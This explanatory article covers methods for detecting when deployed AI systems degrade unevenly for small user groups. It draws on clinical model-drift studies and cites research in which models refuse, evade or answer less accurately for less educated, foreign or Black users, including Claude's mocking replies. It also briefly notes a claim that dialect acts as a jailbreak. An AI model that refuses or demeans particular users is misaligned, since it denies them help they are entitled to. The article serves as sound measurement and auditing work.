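# Detecting when an AI system gets worse for some groups of users and not for others

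## What uneven degradation is, and why small groups make it hard to see

Uneven degradation occurs when the behaviour of an AI system already in use declines more over time for one group of users than for the rest. The group may share a language, region, age band, disability or line of work. For example, after an update, an assistant that answers questions from the public might start refusing ordinary medical questions from people who write in Tagalog, while working as before for everyone else. If those people account for one in a hundred conversations, the assistant's average scores will barely change.

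Much of the research on this problem comes from medicine, where hospitals use models to predict outcomes such as whether a patient will return within a month. The accuracy of these models drifts after deployment because patients, treatments and record systems change. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) uses the term fairness drift for drift that differs between subpopulations. Fairness drift can make a group catch up or fall behind. Uneven degradation is the case where a group falls behind because the model's results for that group got worse.

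Even in medicine, monitoring of any kind is rare. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. The paper also warns that average metrics can hide a decline for particular subgroups of patients. Its framework does not yet cover language models, the technology behind AI assistants. The US standards agency NIST described a growing need to monitor AI systems of all kinds in real-world settings in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (2026).

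### A group's change minus everyone else's

Take any measure on which a higher number is worse, such as the share of reasonable requests that an assistant refuses. Write g₀ for the group's rate in a baseline period and g₁ for its rate now, and write r₀ and r₁ for the rates among the rest of the users in the same two periods. Then:

uneven degradation = (g₁ − g₀) − (r₁ − r₀)

Economists call this a difference in differences. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of changes that applied to everybody, such as a stricter safety policy or a new grader, but only if those changes would have affected the group as much as everyone else. That assumption is sometimes doubtful.

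The same four numbers also make (g₁ − r₁) − (g₀ − r₀), which is the gap now minus the gap at baseline. A gap is the difference between two groups on one measure at one time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, who followed surgical risk models for a decade, computed gaps this way, with 0 as the ideal value. Their main interest was in how the gaps changed, and less in whether one existed when the model was new. An operator can establish a launch gap with one large study, at leisure. A later decline starts on a date nobody knows, and every week of delay costs the group something. Some invented refusal rates illustrate the difference:

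| Case | Group | Everyone else | Gap at baseline | Formula gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old gap, nothing changes | 10% → 10% | 4% → 4% | 6 points | 0 |
| Everyone gets worse | 4% → 12% | 4% → 12% | 0 | 0 |
| Only the group gets worse | 4% → 12% | 4% → 4% | 0 | 8 points |
| Only the others improve | 4% → 4% | 4% → 2% | 0 | 2 points |

In the last row, the formula gives 2 points even though nothing got worse for the group. This is fairness drift without degradation, so a monitor should also require that g₁ exceed g₀. It also needs a tolerance, because a real change can be too small to matter. The test by Dolin and colleagues includes one: it checks whether performance has fallen by more than a threshold set beforehand.

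The choice between percentage points and ratios can determine whether degradation looks uneven. Suppose a stricter filter doubles everyone's refusal rate, from 2% to 4% for most users and from 6% to 12% for one group. The formula gives 4 percentage points of uneven degradation, because the group's rate rose by 6 points and other users' by 2. As ratios, the two increases are equal. Percentage points reflect how many more requests the assistant refuses, which is a fair reason to prefer them.

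A change in a group's request mix, meaning the kinds of questions it asks, can look like degradation. Say an assistant refuses 2% of everyday questions and 12% of medical ones, whoever asks. A group that asks 20% medical questions has a refusal rate of 4%. If an outbreak of illness pushes that share to 50%, the group's refusal rate rises to 7% even though the assistant has not changed.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) addresses a version of this problem in comparing how often 21 open-weight models refuse prompts about different demographic groups. Some groups appeared more often in the toxic prompts, which models refuse more. The paper therefore computes each group's refusal rate separately for benign and toxic prompts, then averages the two rates with the same weights for every group. This correction changed estimates by up to 1.16 points in Llama-3-8B and 2.16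 points in the European model Teuken. The same reweighting works for a group of users over time, with the baseline mix as the weights, but it splits a small group into smaller cells.

### Turning behaviour into numbers

Helpfulness is easiest to score when a task has a checkable result, such as whether code runs. Each conversation then scores 1 or 0, and the group's success rate is the share that score 1. For other tasks, a grader, who may be a person or another model, rates quality on a scale of perhaps 1 to 5, and the measure is the group's average rating. Graders may be less accurate for some groups than for others, which is a separate problem.

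Measuring refusals properly takes two rates. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of requests allowed by the system's own rules that the system refuses. The second rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers. A raw refusal rate combines allowed and harmful requests, so it can rise simply because a group sends more requests that the assistant should refuse. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates across 21 models (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful ones.

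The scoring rule also has to specify how to count partial refusals. *UpSafe°C* (2025) uses 1,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous to compare its method for making models safer with ordinary fine-tuning. The new method led to full refusals on 30% of the prompts, against 40% for fine-tuning, and to partial refusals on nearly 10%, against 1%. It does much better if only full refusals count, but the two are within about a point of each other if partial refusals count too. An update that turned full refusals into partial ones for one group would look like an improvement under the first rule and like no change under the second.

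A grader can measure honesty by counting three kinds of failure: false statements, confident answers the system has no good basis for, and agreement with a user's mistaken belief, which researchers call sycophancy.

In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models 12,165 yes/no questions taken from real Chinese search queries. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. The researchers then repeated each question with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is No" and tracked how each answer changed. When the stated belief was wrong, the share of correct answers fell by at most 5.2 points, but individual answers changed much more than that figure suggests. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones that matched the user's belief, and another 18.4% to "uncertain".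 These are different harms for someone relying on the assistant, but an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them.

Sycophancy scores depend heavily on how the behaviour is provoked. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) uses three common provocations: suggesting a wrong answer, asking "are you sure?", and requesting feedback on a piece of work while claiming to have written it or to dislike it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only questions that the model answers correctly in both orders of the answer options. Even then, all three models flipped more answers after several rounds of disagreement than after one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion also changed the score substantially. An operator therefore has to keep the wording of test questions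 the same in the baseline and current tests. Nobody can fix the wording of live conversations, so a group whose members push back more bluntly may get more flipped answers even if the assistant hasn't changed.

All these measures leave less data to work with. If one conversation in ten contains a mistaken belief, a group with 50 graded conversations a week has about five that can be used to measure sycophancy.

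### What fifty conversations a week can reveal

In a hypothetical example, an operator grades 5,000 conversations a week from an assistant with 20 user groups, and one group supplies 50 of them. For simplicity, each conversation contains one request that the rules allow. The assistant wrongly refuses 4% of these requests in every group until week 9, when the small group's rate rises to 12% and stays there. By the formula, this is 8 points of uneven degradation. In the weekly log, the group's wrong refusals rise from about two to about six.

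The group makes up 1% of the conversations, so the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.08 points, from 4% to 4.08%. Whether anyone could notice depends on the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true rate due only to chance in which conversations were sampled. For a rate p among n independent conversations, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.28 points for 5,000 conversations at 4%. The rise is less than a third of this ordinary weekly variation, so nobody looking at a chart of the overall rate would see it.

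Looking at the group alone makes the shift a hundred times larger, but the noise grows too. With 50 conversations, the standard error is 2.8 points at the old rate and 4.6 at the new one. The errors of two independent rates combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the difference between one week before the jump and one week after has a standard error of 5.37 points. Including the change among everyone else, as the formula requires, raises this only to 5.38, because the other 4,950 conversations give a precise estimate of their own rate. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small group, so for planning one can compare the group with its own past.

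A statistical test turns such a comparison into a decision, but it can give a false alarm when nothing has changed or miss a real change. Power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) gives the usual conventions as a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power. If the operator in the example compares one week with another, the test has roughly 30% power, so failing to detect a change is very poor evidence that the group is fine. Even the 30% figure is rough, because the standard approximation needs at least five expected events and the group has two in a normal week.

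How much data would be enough? Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for comparing two rates p₁ and p₂, with n observations in each period and p̄ as the average of the two rates:

n = [a√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here a is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and b is 0.84 for 80% power. By the formula, detecting a rise from 4% to 12% requires about 180 graded conversations from before the change and 180 from after it. At 50 conversations a week, collecting the 180 new ones takes about three and a half weeks.

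A longer baseline shortens the wait for enough new data. The records cover the eight weeks before the jump, a total of 400 conversations. If all of them serve as the baseline, two to three weeks of new data are enough, depending on which textbook version of the formula is adapted. Lengthening the baseline helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the noise in the new data. It also assumes that the group's rate was steady for all eight weeks.

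Smaller declines take far more conversations to detect. Hickey and colleagues note that halving the effect quadruples the required sample if the variance stays the same. In the example, detecting a rise in refusals from 4% to 8% takes about 550 conversations in each period. That is three times as many as the larger rise needs, rather than four, because rates nearer to zero vary less. For the same reason, helpfulness is harder to monitor than refusals. A fall in task success from 70% to 62% is twice as large as the rise from 4% to 8%, but it also takes about 550 conversations in each period to detect.

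So far the operator has tested only one group, as if they already knew which one to check. If they test 20 groups with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, they will get an average of one false alarm per round even when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one is 64% if the tests are independent. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compares the published scores of nine language models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, each of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were statistically significant at the 5% level when tested alone, but not after correcting for all 36 possible pairings of models.

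The simplest correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, here to 0.25% per group. The sample then has to grow:

| Rise in wrongful refusals | One group tested | 20 groups tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% to 12% | 180 per period (3.6 weeks) | 340 per period (7 weeks) |
| 4% to 8% | 550 per period (11 weeks) | 1,050 per period (21 weeks) |

These figures may be optimistic, because they treat the 50 conversations as independent. If ten people supply five each, they probably are not. If any two conversations from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 50 carry about as much information as 28 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for related items tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

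The usual error bars are also unreliable at this size. At a rate of 4%, the group has no refusals in about one week in eight, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the rate were certain. Simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the same data many times, don't solve the problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that most variants fell short of their nominal coverage even at around 50 items.

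Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which gives sensible results when the rate is near zero. For an ordinary week with two refusals in 50, the Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%. From that week alone, the operator could not rule out that the rate had already reached 12%.

A group of 50 in 5,000 is not unusually small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and six were female, over 80 and Hispanic. Almost half of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 members. According to the paper, analysts tend to drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category. A decline confined to one of these groups is then unlikely to be noticed.

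Three approaches try to do better than waiting or merging. Hierarchical shrinkage estimates each group's rate by combining its own data with data from the other groups, giving the other groups more weight when its own data are few. Sequential testing checks the data as they arrive, using a threshold that keeps repeated checks from raising the overall rate of false alarms. In audit sampling, the operator chooses which conversations to grade, or sends its own test questions, to collect enough data to measure small groups precisely.

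## What happened to surgical risk models over ten years

Davis and colleagues used records of 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2023 to study how a model's performance for different groups changes over time. They rebuilt part of the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator, which has been available for over a decade and estimates a patient's chance of each of 13 complications. The College revises the calculator regularly, but it has not used differences between groups of patients to decide when to revise it or to evaluate the revisions.

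The researchers trained three models on operations from 2013. The models used information available before surgery, excluding race and ethnicity, to estimate a patient's 30-day risk of death, unplanned return to hospital and pneumonia. Each model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers then applied the models to every eligible operation from January 2014 to September 2023. For each quarter, they compared the predictions with outcomes separately for Black and White patients and for women and men. They used stored records, so the predictions did not affect anyone's care.

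Each model ran in two versions. One stayed as it was in 2013, and the other was updated whenever a detector found that predicted risks had moved further from actual outcomes for the patient population as a whole. This follows current practice, in which hospitals maintain a single model and evaluate it on all patients together. Fairness drift can arise because patients or their treatment change more in one group than in another, or because an update helps one group more. Comparing the two versions helps separate these causes.

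### Calibration, specificity and accuracy

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. If a model predicts a 5% risk of pneumonia for each of 1,000 patients, about 50 of them should get it. Davis and colleagues found that in 2013, predicted and observed risk differed by an average of 0.3 percentage points for death, 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.9 for readmission.

Their other main measures need a yes-or-no prediction, so they set a threshold for each model: a predicted risk of 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia. The model flags every patient above the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the complication whom the model flagged. Specificity is the share of patients without the complication whom it left unflagged. Accuracy is the share of all patients it classified correctly, so if q is the share of patients who have the complication:

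accuracy = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × specificity

For death in 2013, q (the share of patients who died) was about 1.1%, sensitivity was 81.8% and specificity was 77.5%, which gives an accuracy of 77.6%. When a complication is this rare, accuracy nearly equals specificity because almost all patients are free of it. A model that flagged nobody would be correct for about 99% of patients but would miss every death. When accuracy and specificity drift together in this study, as they usually do, the two changes are close to a single finding.

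### The gaps between Black and White patients

All three original models got worse over the ten years. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* attributes such drift mainly to changes in who the patients are and in how common the outcome is. Both changes occurred at the veterans' hospitals, where women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5% and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

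The fall in readmissions shows how a model can get worse without changing. A model that kept predicting an average risk of 9.3% would by the end overstate the risk by about a quarter. More patients would then cross the threshold for being flagged, whether or not they went on to be readmitted, so sensitivity would rise while specificity and accuracy fell. The readmission model's results fit this account. Its accuracy fell and its sensitivity rose, and the updates reversed both changes, leaving sensitivity lower than in 2013. Whether the updates helped patients depends on how much worse a missed readmission is than a false alarm.

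This model declined the most overall of the three, but its gaps between Black and White patients stayed stable, even though Black patients returned to hospital more often, particularly between 2016 and 2020. So a large drop in average performance is not evidence that a model is getting worse for one group relative to others.

The pneumonia model's accuracy, by contrast, fell for both groups but faster for Black patients, and the gap grew. In the 2013 test data, the model had been 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients (95% interval 0.3 to 2.3). On those figures, the faster decline would first have erased that advantage and then left the model less accurate for Black patients. Updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

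The calibration gaps by race had no significant trend in any model, with or without updates, apart from a rise in 2023 in the pneumonia and readmission models, which the researchers noted separately. A hospital that tracked only calibration by race would therefore have missed the study's one clear case of fairness drift by race.

### The gaps between women and men

The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three original models. Accuracy almost certainly fell further for men, even though women were the smaller group, at 9% of patients. In 2013 the models were more accurate for women than for men, by 12.5 points for death, 9.6 for readmission and 9.0 for pneumonia. For women to end up behind men by a wider gap, their accuracy would have had to fall at least 18 points more than men's.

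The higher accuracy for women was also a doubtful advantage, because the models missed a larger share of complications in women than in men. Sensitivity was 13.8 points lower for women in the readmission model and 17.9 points lower in the pneumonia model. Accuracy was still higher for women because they had fewer complications and the models had higher specificity for them.

Updates had three different effects on the widening accuracy gaps. In the readmission model they brought the gap back to near its original size. In the mortality model they slowed the widening without undoing it. In the pneumonia model they had no detectable effect, with P values of 0.73 to 0.75. (In their discussion, Davis and colleagues write that updates eased the pneumonia gap somewhat, which those tests do not support.)

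The calibration gap between men and women moved the opposite way. In the original pneumonia model, women's calibration stayed the same for ten years while men's got worse, so the gap narrowed. Updates then corrected the men's predictions more than the women's, and in later years the updated model had a larger gap than the original. The original model was therefore fairer if judged only by the size of the gap, but neither group benefited from the lack of updates.

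| Model and measure | Without updates | With updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readmission accuracy, by race | Both groups got worse, gap stable | Accuracy restored, gap still stable |
| Pneumonia accuracy, by race | Fell faster for Black patients | Both groups improved, gap remained |
| Readmission accuracy, by sex | Gap widened | Gap back near its 2013 size |
| Mortality accuracy, by sex | Gap widened | Gap widened less |
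| Pneumonia accuracy, by sex | Gap widened | No detectable effect |
| Pneumonia calibration, by sex | Gap narrowed as men's predictions got worse | Gap stable, and larger than without updates in later years |

### Why an update for everyone can help one group more

The updates were modest. When the detector raised an alarm, it also returned a window of recent operations, which a statistical procedure used to choose the smallest correction that improved predictions. The options ranged from leaving the model alone, to raising or lowering all the predicted risks, to adjusting them by different amounts at different levels of risk. Over ten years, the procedure corrected the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

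Each of these corrections fits one rule to the pooled data and uses it to adjust every patient's predicted risk. Suppose 900 men and 100 women have operations, and a model predicts a 6% risk for both sexes. The men's true rate then falls to 4% while the women's stays at 6%. The overall rate is now 4.2%, so a correction subtracts 1.8 points from everyone's predicted risk. The error for men shrinks from 2 points to 0.2, while the error for women grows from 0 to 1.8.

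The alarm has the same weakness, since a change among women alone would barely change the total that the detector monitors. The real updates did less damage than the invented correction because they also improved the pneumonia model's calibration for women, though by less than for men. Davis and colleagues suspect the difference arose because the data included 1,580,989 operations on men and only 158,677 on women.

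Correcting each group separately would avoid the problem in principle, but it would require enough recent data from each group to fit the correction, and even this study had trouble with that.

### Small groups in a study of 1.7 million operations

The problem is clearest in the mortality model's discrimination, which is its ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table gives the differences between women and men in the 2013 test data.

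| Measure, mortality model | Women minus men | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 12.5 points | 11.2 to 13.7 |
| Sensitivity | 8.6 points | −22.5 to 21.5 |
| AUC | 0.023 | −0.218 to 0.122 |

Every row uses the same patients and the same model, but the accuracy gap is known to within about a point and the other gaps are hardly known at all. The test data contained a fifth of the year's operations, including about 2,600 on women. At the overall death rate, fewer than 30 of these women would have died, and the actual number was probably lower because women died less often than men. Accuracy is calculated from all 2,600 women, but sensitivity is calculated only from those who died. The AUC compares patients who died with those who survived, so the small number of deaths limits its precision just as much. The interval for the AUC gap is wide enough that the model could rank women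 much worse than men or considerably better.

The interval is narrower when there are more events. The test data included about 6,000 Black patients, of whom around 65 would have died at the average rate. The interval for the AUC gap by race ran from −0.005 to 0.094, less than a third as wide. For readmission, which is about eight times as common as death, the interval for the gap between women and men ran from −0.063 to 0.017.

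Each quarterly check has to work with counts like these. About 3,700 women had operations in an average quarter, and fewer than 40 died. The small group in the running example, with 50 graded conversations a week and a 4% refusal rate, has 26 wrongful refusals in a quarter. The two groups therefore give monitoring a similar number of events to work with, even though the small group has less than a fifth as many observations.

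Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients because they judged the numbers for other groups too small, even in the records of a national hospital system. The records for 2014 to 2023 include 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients, or about 290 operations and perhaps three deaths a quarter. Asian and Pacific Islander patients had about 500 operations a quarter. In 2022, Davis and colleagues had already warned that small organisations may be unable to tell drift from noise, and suggested that hospitals pool their monitoring.

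There is some reason to worry about the groups left out. Byrd et al. (2023), in *Validation of a proprietary deterioration index model*, tested a commercial program that predicts which hospital patients are about to get worse. The program's bias measures were 14% worse for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, and 19% worse for patients who chose not to state their ethnicity. This gap was measured at one time, so it does not show drift, but it affects a group that the veterans' study could not check.

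### How far to trust the trends

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, but used a threshold of P < 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05. Their results cover 108 trends in gaps, from nine measures, three models, two comparisons between groups and two versions of each model. If they tested all of them and nothing had changed, chance would still produce about one result below 0.01. Chance is a poor explanation for the widening accuracy gaps by sex, which appeared in all three models, but the widening gap by race appeared in only one and is more likely to be due to chance.

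The tests also checked for linear trends. They work well for a steady decline over ten years, but a sudden jump, or a decline that later reversed, can leave only a weak slope. The study shows that gaps changed between 2014 and 2023, but because it analyzed every quarter of data at once, it doesn't show how early anyone could have detected the changes.

### Retraining a diabetes model

Recalibration changes a model only slightly, and many operators retrain their models from scratch instead. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) examined how retraining affects different groups, with far fewer patients. It used four public US datasets of glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, about 11,300 patient-weeks in all. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, predicted whether a patient would have more than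 three severe episodes of high blood sugar in a week.

They divided each dataset into six chronological batches, with each patient in only one batch, and compared four policies: never retraining, retraining on all past data, retraining on a random sample of past data, and retraining on only the latest batch. They then compared groups by sex, age, and the education and income of the child's caregivers. The table compares never retraining with retraining on all past data.

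| Groups compared by | AUC, no retraining | AUC, full retraining | AUC gap, no retraining | AUC gap, full retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Age | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Caregiver's education | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Caregiver's income | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Retraining improved average performance every time. The performance gap between groups shrank for sex, grew for education and barely changed for other characteristics. The results from the veterans' hospitals were similarly mixed.

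The gaps are weak evidence, though. The 496 patients are spread over four datasets and six batches, which leaves about 20 patients per batch to test on. Bilionis and colleagues also took the absolute value of each gap before averaging, so noise never cancels out. If the estimated gap between two equally well-served groups has a standard error of 0.10, its average absolute value is 0.08, which is within the table's range of 0.07 to 0.11. Operators tracking small groups should keep the sign of each gap.

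Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch alone consistently enlarged disparities. Their averages support this for age, education and income, compared with retraining on all past data or on a random sample of it. For sex, however, the average difference in sensitivity was smaller with the latest batch (13 points) than with all the data (16) or no retraining (21). It is still plausible that a model trained on one recent batch does worse for a group with few members in that batch, but this study doesn't settle the question.

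The most useful contribution from Bilionis and colleagues may be a different measure, the prediction flip, which occurs when two successive versions of a model give different answers for the same patient-week. They counted a child's predictions as unstable if more than a fifth of them flipped. This applied to 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones, and to 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones. These figures are rough, because such differences can amount to a few children. But flips can be counted without knowing which answer was right, and the researchers found that differences in stability did not always appear in the overall performance scores.

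They also tried letting the model abstain when a patient looked unlike anyone in its training data. This generally improved the remaining predictions, but the model withheld more than a tenth of its predictions for 8.4% of children from lower-income households, compared with 5.3% of children from higher-income ones. A system that abstains on unfamiliar cases will tend to abstain more often for people who are rare in its data.

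### A warning system in daily use

Unlike the surgical and diabetes models, which made their predictions on stored data, the CHARTwatch warning system made predictions on live wards at a large Canadian teaching hospital, and staff acted on them. It estimates which general medicine patients are likely to die or need intensive care, and a high-risk alert starts a set reassessment routine. *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model* (Colacci and colleagues, 2025) compared the system's effects by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood. Studies of this kind are uncommon. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review that includes this one, found that 105 of 121 studies did not address equity.

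The researchers compared patients from late 2020 to mid-2022, when the system was running, with patients from before its introduction, and weighted the two sets to make them similar. To make the comparison fair, they also worked out which earlier patients the system would have flagged. Sensitivity was broadly the same for all groups. Specificity was lower for the oldest patients, so they had more false alarms, but it did not differ meaningfully by sex, homelessness or neighbourhood.

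Staff actions after the alerts differed more between groups than the model's predictions did. Among patients experiencing homelessness, the share with a new code status order, which records whether a patient wants resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. The share did not change significantly among other patients. A set routine may have led staff to hold conversations they had previously missed with this group, though the researchers had no data on how clinicians responded to individual alerts. An audit of the model's predictions alone would not have found this effect.

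Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall. No subgroup had a significant change after correction for multiple comparisons, but with outcomes this rare, that would be expected whether or not the subgroups benefited equally. The researchers did not study combinations, such as older women in poor neighbourhoods, because there were too few events. Race and language were missing from the records or unreliable, so the researchers used neighbourhood statistics as a proxy for race.

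A before-and-after comparison also picks up everything else that changed at the hospital, which in these years included a pandemic. The main evaluation of CHARTwatch guarded against this better by comparing 13,649 general-medicine admissions with 8,470 on specialist wards that had no alerts, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. It used a difference in differences, like the formula for uneven degradation. Repeating this for each subgroup would split both sets of admissions into much smaller ones.

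CHARTwatch also illustrates a problem that Davis and colleagues described in 2022. If an alert leads to treatment that saves a patient, the record shows a flagged patient who survived, which looks like a false alarm. The more a tool helps a group, the worse its specificity for that group can appear, and an update fitted to such data may remove useful signals.

### What carries over to AI assistants

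The relation between averages and gaps is arithmetic, so it also holds outside medicine. The lesson about thresholds also applies to AI assistants, at least those with a filter that scores each request for danger and blocks requests that score above a cutoff. Such a filter's wrongful refusal rate is one minus its specificity. If the operator readjusts the cutoff using all traffic, a group that supplies 1% of the conversations has about 1% of the influence on the new cutoff.

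Counting flips, or changed answers, also works well for AI assistants. An operator can send the same stored requests to the old and new versions and count the flips in each group of users. Assistants often vary their answers even without an update, so the operator also has to send the requests to the old version twice and subtract the flips between those two runs. Someone still has to judge whether the changed answers got worse.

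A change in who uses a system can make the system seem to have got worse, for both clinical models and AI assistants. In their 2022 paper, Davis and colleagues followed a model that predicts suicidal behaviour at a medical centre in Tennessee. The monthly median number of flagged patients that staff had to screen to find one true case was 19 in the model's first year and 136 after February 2021. The number rose because of a decision to apply the model to a much broader set of patients. Among the original population, it was still about 22. For an assistant, the equivalent is a change in the mix of requests.

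The speed and size of the changes in the surgical models are a poor guide to how an AI assistant will change. Davis and colleagues left one version of each model untouched while patients and practice changed, and gave the other a handful of small corrections. The operator of an assistant may replace the whole model in a day, so a sudden jump like the one in the running example is at least as likely as a ten-year decline. The hospital data give no indication of how often such jumps affect one group more than others.

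The largest difference is that a hospital eventually learns its patients' outcomes. Within 30 days of an operation, its records show whether the patient died, came back or caught pneumonia. They cover nearly every patient, and nobody has to judge the model's prediction. Measuring calibration and sensitivity requires these outcomes. When an assistant explains a drug's side effects or refuses to, usually nothing later records whether the answer was right or what the user did next. A grader has to score the answer instead, which takes time or money. A veterans' hospital could check a model on every woman it operated on, but the operator in the running example knows only about the 50 graded conversations.

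## What is known about AI assistants

Because nobody records how an assistant's answers turn out, researchers study uneven treatment mostly by experiment. They send a model the same question several times, change only what it can infer about the user, and compare the answers. This measures the gap between groups at one point in time. The evidence about declines is separate, and the most detailed comes from two accounts in which Anthropic explained why its Claude models had got worse for some users.

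### Biographies in front of exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which newer models have long since replaced. They asked each model 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They put a short biography of the user before each question, except in a control run. One biography described a neuroscientist from Boston. Another, written in broken English, described Alexei, a man with little schooling from a Russian village. The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused.

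| User in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Only Claude refused any group of users much more often than others, and it did so only for users who were both foreign and less educated. For example, it would not tell some of these users when ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the same question correctly for everyone else. Comparing users by education alone, or by origin alone, would have made the difference in refusals look smaller. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users.

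Claude, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA when given a biography of a less educated user or a non-native speaker than when given no biography. The largest drop was on SciQ, in a comparison of biographies that were as similar as possible except for education and country. Claude answered 95.6% correctly with no biography, 94.8% for an educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. Refusals counted as incorrect, so some of that drop comes from refusals rather than wrong answers. GPT-4 stayed within a point of its no-biography score for all four users. Llama 3 lost between 12 and 23 points with every biography, including the educated American's, which suggests that adding any biography lowered its accuracy.

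Poole-Dayan and colleagues caution that people rarely introduce themselves this way, and that the biographies, mostly written by a language model, may be caricatures that exaggerate the results. Their results give some reason to suspect exaggeration. With a second set of biographies for less educated Iranians, Claude scored about 80% on SciQ instead of 69%. With biographies adapted from those of real PhD students, it scored 91% to 93% for Iranians. Claude did worse for Iranians in nearly all of these comparisons, but the size of the gap depended heavily on how the biography was written.

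### Saying who you are and sounding like it

Alexei's biography stated his background and also imitated his English, so the experiment cannot show which of the two Claude responded to. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tried to separate the effects of stated identity and dialect in two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked the models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, the user did not state an identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (a colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English.

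Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse a Singaporean. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were explicit, and 15 of those went to users who said they were White, more than to any other group. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. These may reflect ordinary confusion about a sentence fragment, though the fragments were the same for every user. An operator who counted only explicit refusals would have missed the gap against Black users.

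Haq and Saldías also conclude that dialect works like a jailbreak, a way around a model's safety training, because refusals almost disappeared in their statistical model when users wrote in dialect. The raw counts support this less well. Gemma gave 630 evasive answers to users whose biography said they were Black and 116 to users who wrote in African American English, out of about 2,200 prompts each. But it gave only 95 to users who wrote in standard English without a biography, so most of the drop from 630 to 116 probably comes from leaving out the biography. Singlish did reduce evasions, to 16, but the study used a single opening line to represent the dialect.

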